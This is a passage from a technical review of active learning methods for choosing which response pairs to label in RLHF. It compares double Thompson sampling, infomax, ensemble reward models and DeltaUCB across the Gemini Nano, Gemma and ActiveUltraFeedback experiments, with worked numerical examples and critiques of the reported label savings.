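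If the single reward model's scores matched the averages, low-temperature Boltzmann selection would also pick A and B. But if every member gave a fifth candidate, E, a score of 2.5, E would have the second-highest average, and Boltzmann selection would compare it with A. Double Thompson sampling would still compare A with B, because no member ranks E first. It favors a response that might be the best over one that is probably good.

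### Results and the reason infomax fell behind

Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rates. It needed about 3,000 labels to match the win rate that passive sampling achieved with 30,000. Boltzmann selection was the best rule that used a single reward model, but it fell well short of double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later dropped far behind double Thompson sampling.

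Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax gathers information whether or not it helps find the best response. In the example, all three members already rank C and D below A and B. Labeling C and D would settle the largest disagreement, but best-of-N sampling would return neither response. A label for A and B would directly help determine which response the system should give.

This explanation also fits infomax's strong start. Early in training, the heads still have to learn broad patterns, such as that a complete answer usually beats an evasive one, and they can learn these as well from two poor responses as from any other pair. Later, the remaining uncertainty is about narrower distinctions, and resolving it for two poor responses probably reveals less about the good ones.

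The team's measure of success also favoured double Thompson sampling. Best-of-100 sampling depends only on which response scores highest, so mistakes in ranking the other 99 don't affect the result. Gleave and Irving's test instead measured accuracy on ordinary pairs, which may be why Thompson sampling had not helped there. Infomax might work better for a reward model that has to rank mediocre responses correctly.

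The tenfold saving in labels may also be an overestimate, because the program kept only the latest 3,200 labels. By the time passive sampling had used 30,000, the program had discarded most of them. The heads may have retained some of what they learned from the discarded labels, but a developer with 30,000 labels would normally train on all of them, and passive sampling might then have done better. Double Thompson sampling matched passive sampling after about 3,000 labels, before the program had discarded any.

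The comparison with Boltzmann selection has a different weakness, because double Thompson sampling used an ensemble and Boltzmann selection used a single head. Eisenstein and colleagues had found that averaging several reward models by itself improves best-of-N sampling, so some of the gap could come from better scoring of the final candidates. This can't explain the gap between double Thompson sampling and infomax, because both used ensembles.

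In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested more cleanly whether the choice of pairs matters. They trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts and used an ensemble to pick the best of its responses. With the same kind of ensemble in both versions, choosing pairs by a form of Thompson sampling gave higher win rates than drawing them at random. Because the policy itself was learning, though, the experiment doesn't show how much of DeepMind's 2024 saving came from the choice of pairs.

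Dwaracherla and colleagues speculate that with billions of labels, the saving in labels might grow to several orders of magnitude. But their win-rate curves all appear to level off, so a very large saving could correspond to a small difference in quality, as with BAL-PM.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also followed the two models' predictions for a single prompt and two responses. The simulated labeller preferred one response 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 labels, the ensemble trained with double Thompson sampling favoured that response, whereas the single model trained with Boltzmann selection favoured the other. The ensemble had sometimes been wrong before then, but its range of uncertainty always included the right answer. The researchers credit its recovery to the uncertainty estimates, though one example is weak evidence for this. The prompt came from the evaluation set, so the program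 never requested a label for it, and the ensemble must have corrected itself through labels on other prompts.

### Testing predictions in pairs

The team also checked whether the ensemble's uncertainty was informative. They treated the ensemble as an epistemic neural network, which Osband, Wen and colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper of the same name. Such a network takes a random number as an extra input. If the output for a given prompt and response changes with that number, the network has epistemic uncertainty about that pair. In an ensemble, the number selects which member to use.

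In image classification, Osband and colleagues added a small network to an existing one and got better estimates than from an ensemble of 100 full networks. The combined network had fewer parameters than two of the full networks. Dwaracherla and colleagues expect that such designs could also improve on their ten heads.

The log loss that reward models minimise in training can't be used to tell a toss-up from a lack of data when it is calculated on one label at a time. For comparison B in the first section, the four members' probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.5. The ensemble's log loss on one label is therefore 0.693 whichever response wins, the same as for a single model that outputs 0.5.

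The two models differ when they predict two labels for that comparison together. The single model treats the labels as independent and gives each of the four possible outcomes a probability of 0.25. Each ensemble member also treats them as independent, but averaging the members' predictions gives a probability of 0.375 that both labels pick the left-hand response, 0.375 that both pick the right-hand one, and 0.125 for each of the two split outcomes. The ensemble therefore predicts that the labels will probably match, but not which response they will pick.

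| Share of labellers who prefer the left-hand response | Joint log loss of the single model | Joint log loss of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.386 | 1.179 |
| 50% | 1.386 | 1.530 |

The ensemble has the lower loss if most labellers prefer the same response, but the higher loss if they are evenly split. Disagreement among its members therefore lowers the joint loss only when labels could resolve it. Osband and colleagues prove that a model with low loss on single predictions can still lead to decisions no better than guessing, whereas low joint loss guarantees decisions close to the best possible.

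A useful test must also include different comparisons, because a label on one should change the prediction for another only if the two are related. Comparisons drawn at random from a large pool are rarely related closely enough to test this. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) solves the problem with dyadic sampling, which draws two inputs and then fills a longer list, of ten for example, by picking repeatedly from those two. The repeats test whether the model would learn from a label. Using two inputs instead of one also tests whether the model would wrongly change its prediction for an unrelated input. In a simple prediction task with five or more input dimensions, ten dyadic inputs were enough to separate an ideal model from one that always predicted 0.5, while even 10,000 independently drawn inputs barely separated them.

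Dwaracherla and colleagues trained an ensemble and a single reward model on 40,000 labels each. The two had similar losses on single predictions, but the ensemble's dyadic joint loss was much lower. The researchers call this comparison a sanity check. It is fairly easy to pass, because a single model cannot represent epistemic uncertainty at all, so even a rough estimate can do better. The result shows that the members' disagreement contains information, but not how well it identifies the comparisons the ensemble has got wrong. Gleave and Irving had measured that relationship and found it weak.

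### A simulated labeller and a fixed policy

Gemini Pro provided both the training labels and the final judgements, so the experiment could not reveal its errors. Coste and colleagues' simulation had the same limitation. Gemini Pro's labels also followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which human choices may not do. Dwaracherla and colleagues made the labeller much larger than the reward models so that its preferences would be harder to learn, as human preferences are, but they did not repeat the experiment with people.

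The policy never changed either. All the candidates came from the original Gemini Nano, however many labels the program collected. The reward model could be used to choose the best of 100 responses, but Gemini Nano itself did not learn to write better ones, so anyone using the result would have to generate 100 responses for every answer. The team chose this method partly because the results of policy training depend heavily on its settings, which would have made the selection rules harder to compare.

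The fixed policy may also explain why the win rates levelled off. Liu and colleagues reproduced the fixed-policy design alongside versions that updated the policy. The fixed-policy version stopped improving once the reward model had converged, which they attribute to the limits of the policy. Dwaracherla and colleagues point instead to the limited capacity of the reward model. But the size of its head was probably not the main constraint, because widening the single head from 128 units to as many as 2,048 brought no substantial gain in their tests of uncertainty estimates.

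Updating the policy can also change which selection rule works best. Liu and colleagues compared double Thompson sampling with a rule much like infomax and with a hybrid of the two. The hybrid chooses one response by Thompson sampling, then the partner the ensemble is most uncertain about. Double Thompson sampling sent labellers the best responses, which matters when the labellers are users who want good answers. But the policy improved faster with the infomax-like rule, and fastest with the hybrid.

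This reverses the order that Dwaracherla and colleagues found, possibly because the two studies used their labels differently. In the Gemini Nano experiment, the labels trained only the reward model, which needed to distinguish the best responses from one another. Liu and colleagues also used theirs to train the policy directly. Double Thompson sampling tends to choose two responses of similar quality, and Liu and colleagues suggest that such pairs produce only small updates to the policy. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, likewise found that the method often paired two strong answers, which made weak training examples. Double Thompson sampling can therefore choose poor examples for training a policy even when it is good at finding the best of 100 responses.

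## The 2026 Gemma experiment: updating the policy while choosing comparisons

Three of the four researchers behind the Gemini Nano experiment later replaced its fixed policy with one that learns. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, published in March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family, updating both the policy and the reward model after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy did as well as one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. They project that a million labels would match ordinary training on a billion. They went back to choosing comparisons with the variance rule, infomax, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024.

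### One main head and a hundred pairs of networks

The reward model has a main head with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. This head is trained together with the backbone, and its scores are used to train the policy. An ensemble of 100 further members shares the backbone and is used only to choose comparisons.

Each member k adds the outputs of two small networks:

r_k(x, y) = f_k(x, y) + g_k(x, y)

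The first network, f_k, has two hidden layers of 256 units, and its random weights never change. The second, g_k, has layers of 1,024 units and learns from the labels. The design comes from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018), which calls the fixed network a prior function because it represents the assumptions built into an ensemble member before training.

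Training changes g_k until the sum of the two networks fits the labels. Where there are plenty of labels, each g_k learns to cancel its fixed network's errors, so the members agree. Their random differences remain where there are no labels from which to learn this correction. In the invented example below, "lead" means the first response's score minus the second's.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
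|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pair: lead from the fixed network | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Familiar pair: lead from the trained network | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability that the first response wins | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Unfamiliar pair: lead from the fixed network | −1.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Unfamiliar pair: lead from the trained network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that the first response wins | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

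The variance of the probabilities is zero for the familiar pair and 0.087 for the unfamiliar one, so the rule would send the unfamiliar pair to the labeller. In practice, a trained network rarely contributes exactly zero on unfamiliar text, because it generalises. If all 100 trained networks generalise in the same way, they can still make the same mistake.

Random starting weights alone give weaker protection. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) proves that in linear regression, ensemble members that differ only in their starting weights all reach the same solution, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty. Ordinary neural networks keep some differences, but in the paper's classification experiments, adding prior functions and resampled data improved the ensembles significantly.

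The Gemini Nano ensemble had kept its heads different from each other by pulling each head's weights towards their starting values. Osband and colleagues show that, for linear models with suitably noisy data, this pull is equivalent to using the fixed network, and both give exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. In their reinforcement-learning tests with deep networks, the fixed network worked significantly better. They suggest that a prior belief is easier to express about one output than about a huge number of weights, and that starting weights are already chosen to help training go well.

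A useful spread must also shrink as labels arrive. Osband and colleagues prove that dropout, one of the methods in *RewardUQ*, can fail to do this, because with a fixed dropout rate its spread is the same whether the training data contain each example once or many times.

The Gemma ensemble leaves out part of the 2018 design, in which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer also gave each member its own noisy or resampled version of the data. As Asghari and colleagues describe them, the 100 Gemma members all learn from the same labels. The 2022 work on ensembles found that resampling adds little when the noise is similar across inputs and prior functions are well tuned, but helps significantly when the signal-to-noise ratio varies a lot between inputs. Gleave and Irving found that the noise in human choices between summaries varies a great deal from pair to pair, so resampling might have improved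 the Gemma ensemble too.

A large ensemble may not be necessary. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) found that one small added network could match large ensembles in decision problems, as it had in image classification, with a tiny fraction of the computation. But 100 small heads add so little computation to a backbone of nine billion parameters that there is little reason to replace them.

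### One round of training

Each round starts with 64 prompts. The current policy writes 16 responses to each, or 1,024 in all, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt. Every ensemble member predicts the outcome of every pair. For each prompt, the program picks the pair with the largest variance among the 100 predicted probabilities and sends it to a simulated labeller. This favours pairs whose responses differ in substance over pairs that differ only in wording.

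The 64 labels then train the reward model in two steps. The first updates the main head and the backbone together, using the ordinary preference loss. The second freezes the backbone and updates each of the 100 trained networks separately with the same loss. Each round also trains the policy on the reward model's scores, and the next round uses the updated policy and reward model. At 64 labels per round, 20,000 labels take about 310 rounds.

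The policy learns only from the main head, so disagreement among the ensemble members affects which comparisons the program selects for labelling but never lowers the reward for a response whose score is uncertain. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, had used their ensembles to make the reward more conservative. The Gemma system guards against overrated responses by labelling what the policy is currently writing.

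### The small positive constant

The policy learns by a variant of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. The basic method samples a response y, obtains a signal s for how good it is, and changes the policy's weights in proportion to

(s + ε) · gradient of log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response. A positive signal makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Standard REINFORCE has no ε. Asghari and colleagues add this small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. If two responses have signals of 0.2 and −0.2, a constant of 0.05 turns them into 0.25 and −0.15.

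They introduced it because RLHF runs commonly "tank", meaning the policy gets worse as training continues. Without a way to prevent this, updating the policy hundreds of times would have been pointless.

Research on a related problem helps explain why the constant might help. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) studies training on responses written by an older or different policy. Negative signals are dangerous there because the objective improves without limit as a bad response's probability falls. Cutting the probability from 1% to 0.1% improves the objective as much as cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01%, and training keeps pushing it down because the bad response stays in the data. A policy that learns only from its own fresh responses is safer, since it soon stops writing the bad one.

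Le Roux and colleagues prove that a positive constant ε pulls the policy towards whatever policy produced the data. Suppose the current policy writes response A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The constant raises A's logit (the number the policy turns into a probability) by 0.2ε for each sample of A and lowers it by 0.8ε for each sample of B. If the samples come from the current policy, the average change is 0.8 × 0.2ε − 0.2 × 0.8ε = 0, so the constant has no effect on average. If they come from an older policy that wrote each response half the time, the average change is 0.5 × 0.2ε − 0.5 × 0.8ε = −0.3ε, which moves the policy back towards the older one.

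Others had done much the same thing by lowering the baseline, a number that REINFORCE often subtracts from every reward. Lowering it by 0.05 has the same effect as adding 0.05 to every signal. Arnal (2025) showed that a policy trained on another policy's responses is guaranteed to improve if the baseline is below the expected reward. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes REINFORCE with a lower baseline as ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that makes the policy imitate its older responses. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) interprets the lower baseline as pessimism, the principle that a learner should distrust options on which it has little data. Its proof applies to training that also has a KL penalty.

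None of these results fully explains the Gemma case, because the Gemma policy writes new responses in every round and the gap between old and new should be small. One possible explanation is that the cancellation holds only on average. In any single update, the constant raises the probability of the responses the policy sampled and lowers the probability of all the others, including nearly all possible gibberish. Over many updates, this might keep the policy close to sensible text, though it might also slowly reduce output diversity. The constant has to be small, because if it exceeded the size of the largest negative signal, the policy would learn to repeat even its worst responses, though less strongly than its best.

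### Working online or choosing pairs

The study compares four methods, all starting from the same Gemma model.

| Method | When the policy changes | Pairs that get a label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once all the labels are in | From the starting policy |
| Periodic | After each large batch of labels | From the latest policy |
| Online | After every 64 labels | From the current policy |
| Online with ensemble selection | After every 64 labels | The pair with the highest variance for each prompt |

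The researchers measured the win rate, or how often the labeller preferred the trained policy's response to the starting model's. Periodic and online training both beat offline training, but neither matched ensemble selection. Offline training needed more than 200,000 labels to reach the win rate that ensemble selection reached with 20,000.

The benefit of working online is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that reward models become less reliable as the policy moves away from their training data. Offline labels all describe the starting policy's responses, so collecting more of them improves the reward model mainly on text that the policy will soon stop producing. Online labels describe the current policy's responses.

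Asghari and colleagues report the tenfold saving in labels only for the full method, so we can't tell exactly how much came from training online and how much from choosing pairs. The two savings multiply. If online training without an ensemble needed 50,000 labels to reach the same win rate, training online would account for a fourfold saving and choosing pairs for a further 2.5-fold. Online training alone beat offline training, so choosing pairs must have contributed less than tenfold. The tenfold saving in the Gemini Nano experiment is a different quantity, because that experiment kept the policy fixed and used random choice of pairs as its baseline.

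Even the comparison between the two online methods doesn't quite isolate the effect of ensemble selection, because the method that uses it trains its policy on a main head with two hidden layers, while the other three methods use a linear head. The extra layers may matter little, since the backbone is also being trained. But a clean test would use the same head for both online methods and select pairs at random for one of them.

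### The projected 1,000-fold saving

The 1,000-fold figure comes from fitting a curve to the win rates of the offline method and another to those of ensemble selection:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. The win rate is 50% when n equals a, and the shortfall from 100% then shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in labels. The shortfall shrinks faster when b is larger.

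Two methods have the same win rate when (n / a)^b is the same for both. It follows that the saving grows in proportion to

n^(b₁/b₂ − 1)

where n is the number of labels the better method uses, and b₁ and b₂ are the exponents for ensemble selection and offline training. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b₁ has to be about 2.2 times b₂. The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. With a ratio of 1.5 the saving at a million labels would be about 70-fold, and with 2.5 it would be about 3,500-fold. If the exponents were equal, it would stay at tenfold.

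The curve also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. This is doubtful for prompts with a short correct answer that the starting model already gives, because the labeller has no reason to prefer the trained policy's identical answer more than half the time. If the Gemma curves level off, as those in the Gemini Nano experiment appeared to, the projected saving has no clear meaning. Offline training might then never reach the better method's win rate, and the saving would be infinite even if the two policies were almost equally good.

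The projected 1,000-fold reduction in labels also goes far beyond the data, so it is closer to a conjecture than a result, unlike the measured tenfold reduction. It equates a million labels for ensemble selection with a billion for offline training, which is 5,000 times the 200,000 in the measured comparison. The experiment had about 200,000 training prompts, so a billion labels would mean either 5,000 comparisons per prompt or vastly more prompts, and the fitted curve doesn't distinguish between them.

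### Why the variance rule might work better here

In 2024, infomax apparently wasted labels on poor responses that best-of-100 sampling would never return. Several changes in the 2026 design should reduce this problem.

The most important factor is probably how the reward model is used. REINFORCE trains the policy on ordinary responses, good and bad, so the reward model has to score all of them sensibly, and it becomes useful to label which of two mediocre responses is better. The success of an infomax-like rule in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the policy was also learning, supports this explanation.

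The candidate responses also change as the policy learns. Gemini Nano kept producing the same kinds of poor response, and infomax could keep choosing them. An improving policy writes fewer poor responses, so the pairs the ensemble members disagree about increasingly involve responses that matter.

The 2026 experiment also trains the backbone, which Dwaracherla and colleagues had left to future work. A label on a poor pair can therefore improve the features that the reward model uses for every response, whereas in the 2024 system it could only adjust the heads.

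Better variance estimates may have helped too. By the formula from Hahami and colleagues, a variance estimated from 10 members has a relative error of about 47%, compared with 14% for 100 members. Infomax picks the pair with the highest estimate, so it is prone to pick pairs whose variance is overestimated, especially when it searches many pairs. It searched 4,950 pairs per prompt in 2024 and 120 in 2026. Infomax was already sensitive to the details of training in 2024, when Dwaracherla and colleagues found that it benefited from more training steps after each batch of labels, while the other methods began to overfit.

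The reasoning above came after the results. Asghari and colleagues did not include double Thompson sampling among their four methods, so their experiment shows that the variance rule can work well while the policy is being updated, but not that it works better than double Thompson sampling.

### Simulated labels, private prompts and no replication

The simulated labeller was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. As in the Gemini Nano experiment, it supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts. Using one model for both is a greater concern when the policy is updated. Best-of-100 sampling can only pick from responses Gemini Nano would have written anyway, whereas a policy updated hundreds of times can move towards responses the labeller overrates. A method that learns efficiently from the labels would also learn the labeller's mistakes efficiently,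 and this would raise its win rate.

The newsletter The Weekly Salt, in *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, accepts the saving measured in simulation but doubts that the projected saving would hold with real annotators, different prompts or stronger starting models. That seems about right, because people are inconsistent in ways that a simulated labeller is not. They also take time to answer, which makes updating after every 64 labels harder to organise. A company with many users comparing responses at once could manage this more easily than one relying on a small team of contractors.

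Outsiders can't readily check the result because the prompts are private and the published recipe is incomplete. For example, the recipe gives the width of every network in the ensemble but not the scale of the fixed networks' outputs, which determines how much the members disagree before any labels arrive. In 2024 the team tuned a similar scale, trying values from 0.1 to 10. Someone who rebuilt the system and found no benefit from selection couldn't tell whether the method had failed or the scale was wrong.

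No independent replication seems to have appeared. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, cite the Gemma study but did not run its algorithm; they tested their own method against three others. They object that methods of this kind choose carefully between responses but request a label for every prompt, including those on which the reward model is already reliable. In the Gemma study, Asghari and colleagues list choosing the prompts as future work.

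## ActiveUltraFeedback: building a preference dataset from thirty models

In the Gemini Nano and Gemma experiments, one language model wrote all the responses. Preference datasets for general use often draw on many models, so the answers to a prompt can vary widely in quality. UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of this kind, has about 60,000 prompts. Melikidze and colleagues at ETH Zurich kept its prompts, collected new answers from thirty models and used an ensemble to choose which two to compare. Their system, ActiveUltraFeedback, uses the code and uncertainty estimates from *RewardUQ*, with which it shares three authors. Policies trained on pairs chosen by older selection rules did worse than those trained on random pairs. Two new rules, which pair a probably good answer with a probably bad one, did much better.

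### Thirty answers and one label per prompt

The program works through the prompts in batches of 64, in five steps.

1. Thirty open-weight models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, answer each prompt. For variety, each also gets a randomly chosen instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest.
2. The ensemble predicts a score and a spread for every answer.
3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty answers.
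4. A large language model, Qwen3-235B, rates both answers, and the one with the higher rating becomes the preferred answer.
5. The ensemble trains on the new labels together with earlier ones.

After about 950 batches, every prompt has one labelled pair. The team then trains Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the finished dataset, once as a policy (using DPO) and once as a reward model. This final training does not use the ensemble.

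The ensemble follows the *RewardUQ* design of 20 small heads on a frozen backbone, here a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model that Skywork had already tuned for reward prediction. The bounds on an answer's score are again the mean plus or minus β times the spread (the heads' standard deviation), with β set to 1 or 2. They also give bounds on the probability that answer y beats answer y′:

highest plausible probability = sigmoid(upper bound of y − lower bound of y′)

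lowest plausible probability = sigmoid(lower bound of y − upper bound of y′)

These bounds allow for the ensemble overrating one answer while underrating the other. Like the confidence measure in *RewardUQ*, they treat the two answers separately, so they can be far too wide for similar answers.

### Five rules applied to four answers

In this invented example there are four answers instead of thirty, and β is 1.

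| Answer | Mean score | Spread | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.2 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The first new rule, double reversed Thompson sampling, draws a random score for each answer, with every value between that answer's bounds equally likely. It picks the answer with the highest score, then draws new scores and picks the answer with the lowest. If the first draws for A, B, C and D are 1.9, 1.6, 0.4 and −0.9, it picks A. If the second draws are 2.2, 1.5, −0.3 and −1.1, it picks D. Over many repetitions, it pairs A with D 62% of the time, B with D 22%, A with C 12% and B with C 4%.

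DeltaUCB, the other new rule, is deterministic. It picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from the upper bound of one answer to the lower bound of the other. The gap is 2.3 + 1.2 = 3.5 for A and D, and 2.3 + 1.5 = 3.8 for A and C, so DeltaUCB picks A and C. C has a higher average score than D across the heads, but its score is so uncertain that C could be the worse of the two.

The older rules choose different pairs. Infomax picks C and D, because the probability that C beats D could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.94, the widest range of any pair. Double Thompson sampling picks A and B, the only answers that can rank first in a draw.

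MaxMinLCB also picks A and B. Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, describe it as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader picks the answer with the best worst case. A's lowest plausible chance of winning is 0.38 against B, 0.55 against C and 0.92 against D, so its worst case is 0.38, compared with 0.29 for B and less than 0.03 for C and D. The follower then picks the toughest opponent for A, which is B. The rule aims to minimise regret, defined for each comparison as

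[P(best answer beats y) + P(best answer beats y′) − 1] / 2

If y and y′ are both as good as the best answer, each probability is 0.5 and the regret is zero. The rule therefore tends towards comparing two excellent answers.

### The delta learning hypothesis

The new rules build on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if neither is better than what the policy already writes.

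One of their experiments counted bold section headings. A small Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. After training to imitate answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. When it was instead trained with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and pairing answers with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference between the paired answers and gone far beyond the number of headings in either.

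The same approach worked for general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Tulu 3 to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, without having anyone judge which were better. Tulu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Its original preference data, which used much larger models to write the answers and GPT-4o to rate them, raised the score to 63.0.

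To explain this, they analysed a simple classifier that learns from two flawed teachers. Training moves the classifier towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, which is partly towards the truth because the better teacher is closer to it. The teachers' errors also affect the result, but when the classifier has many dimensions, those errors seldom line up with its own. Geng and colleagues prove that most pairs of teachers will then improve the classifier, provided training stops before it picks up too many of their errors.

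Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made Tulu 3 worse. Geng and colleagues suggest that, with these pairs, DPO was teaching the policy to avoid answers better than its own.

### Results for policies

Melikidze and colleagues also tested four rules that use no ensemble. The random rule picks any two of the thirty answers. The rule behind the original UltraFeedback dataset has the judge rate four random answers, then pairs the best with one of the others. The best-and-worst rule has the judge rate all thirty, then pairs the best with the worst. The fixed Qwen rule, which follows Geng and colleagues, needs no judge because it always labels a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer as preferred to a 0.6-billion-parameter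 one's.

The table shows the judge's average ratings of the paired answers, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the gains over the untrained model in percentage points. The policy gain is an average over four tests: GSM8K (school maths), IFEval (following instructions), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) and AlpacaEval 2 (a win rate judged by a language model). RewardBench 2 tests the reward model.

| Rule | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Policy gain | RewardBench 2 gain |
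|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 4.75 | 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of thirty | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Fixed Qwen pair | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
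| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The policy generally gained more when the gap in quality between the two answers was larger. Every rule with an average gap of at least 1.6 gained more than 11 points, and every rule with a gap below 1 gained less than 5. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB paired excellent answers with others almost as good. Infomax mostly chose answers from small, older models. The ensemble was uncertain about these answers because their quality was erratic, but it rated the large models' answers as good with little uncertainty.

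Random choice did poorly even though its gap of 0.96 is above the point where Geng and colleagues saw results level off, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The judge always marks the higher-rated answer as preferred, so random pairs would show a gap even if all thirty models were equally good on average. In the Qwen pairings, the larger model's answer counted as preferred even when it was worse, which lowered the average gap.

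Others have argued that the preferred answer matters most. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that improving the preferred answers consistently helped, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. The results here point the other way. The UltraFeedback rule and double reversed Thompson sampling chose preferred answers of equal quality (4.75), but the second rule's rejected answers were much worse and its policy gained about nine points more. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Pan, Cai and colleagues also derive a formula for the policy that DPO produces:

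trained policy ∝ starting policy · (preferred / rejected)^(1/b)

Here, "preferred" and "rejected" are the probabilities that a given answer appears in each role, and b is a constant that limits how far the policy moves. If the same strong models supply both answers, the ratio is close to 1 and the policy hardly changes. Rejected answers may matter a great deal until they are clearly different from the preferred ones, and little after that.

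### One-sixth of the labels

With either new rule, 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs produced a better policy than 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule or by any of the older ensemble rules. The claim that the system needs as little as one-sixth of the labels comes from this result, though Melikidze and colleagues limit it to "some settings" in a summary for general readers. Reward models needed more labels, about 40,000 pairs, to match those trained on the full dataset built without active selection.

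The one-sixth figure is of little use for judging how quickly results improve under the other rules, because random choice was still about eight points behind double reversed Thompson sampling with all 60,000 pairs. Nobody knows how many more pairs it would have needed to catch up, or whether it would have caught up at all.

AlpacaEval 2 also contributes the most to the average gain, where double reversed Thompson sampling gains 25.9 points and DeltaUCB gains 28.1. On the other three tests, the new rules still lead by a smaller margin, with average gains of 8.3 and 6.7 points, compared with 3.6 for random choice.

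The published figures are probably somewhat high, because the team tuned three settings for each ensemble rule on the same benchmarks it used for the final comparison. When the team repeated the new rules with five random seeds, the average policy gains were 11.4 points for double reversed Thompson sampling and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random choice.

### Reward models need the middling answers too

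The repeats changed the results more for reward models. The average gains on RewardBench 2 fell to 27.7 points for double reversed Thompson sampling and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the single result for random choice. The original UltraFeedback pairs averaged 29.8 over five training runs. The repeats may have used settings tuned for policies, which would explain part of the fall. But the new rules beat random choice in seven of eight comparisons across four sets of prompts, so they may have a small advantage.

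*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) offers a reason why random choice does so well here. The paper studies reward models trained on pairs that match the best of N answers with either the worst or a random one. A larger N widens the gap in quality, so the reward model learns more from each comparison. But fewer comparisons then involve middling answers, so the model learns less about how to rank those. The paper recommends a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when they are plentiful. The new rules come close to pairing the best of thirty answers with the worst, which should help most at the start, while random pairs cover the whole range of quality.

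The fixed Qwen pair gave the largest policy gain in the table but by far the smallest gain in the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the small gain to the data's lack of diversity. Every comparison pairs the same large model with the same small one, so a reward model could do well in training just by recognising which of them wrote an answer.

### What the ensemble adds

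For policies trained with DPO, the gap in quality seems to account for most of the gain. The fixed Qwen pair uses neither an ensemble nor labels, yet it gave a higher average gain than both new rules on all four sets of prompts. It was less reliable with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, where it gained 9.8 and 14.5 points, compared with 15.8 and 18.1 for double reversed Thompson sampling. Random choice also did much better with these methods, gaining 12.3 and 16.6 points, but only with the large dataset. The poor results for random pairs are therefore partly due to DPO.

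Which models were in the pool mattered as much as the selection rule. Double reversed Thompson sampling gained 1.7 points with only the 15 largest models, because there were few bad answers to choose. It gained 7.3 with the 15 smallest and 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest, not far below the 11.2 it gained with all thirty in the same test.

The ensemble's clearest contribution is finding good and bad answers with few ratings. Double reversed Thompson sampling needs two ratings per prompt, compared with thirty for the best-and-worst rule, and its average gap was 2.78, or 84% of the largest available. Policies trained on the two kinds of data performed similarly. The method reduces only the judging, since all thirty models still have to write their answers. Generating the answers took about 600 GPU hours and rating them all took another 600, while rating two per prompt would take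 about 40.

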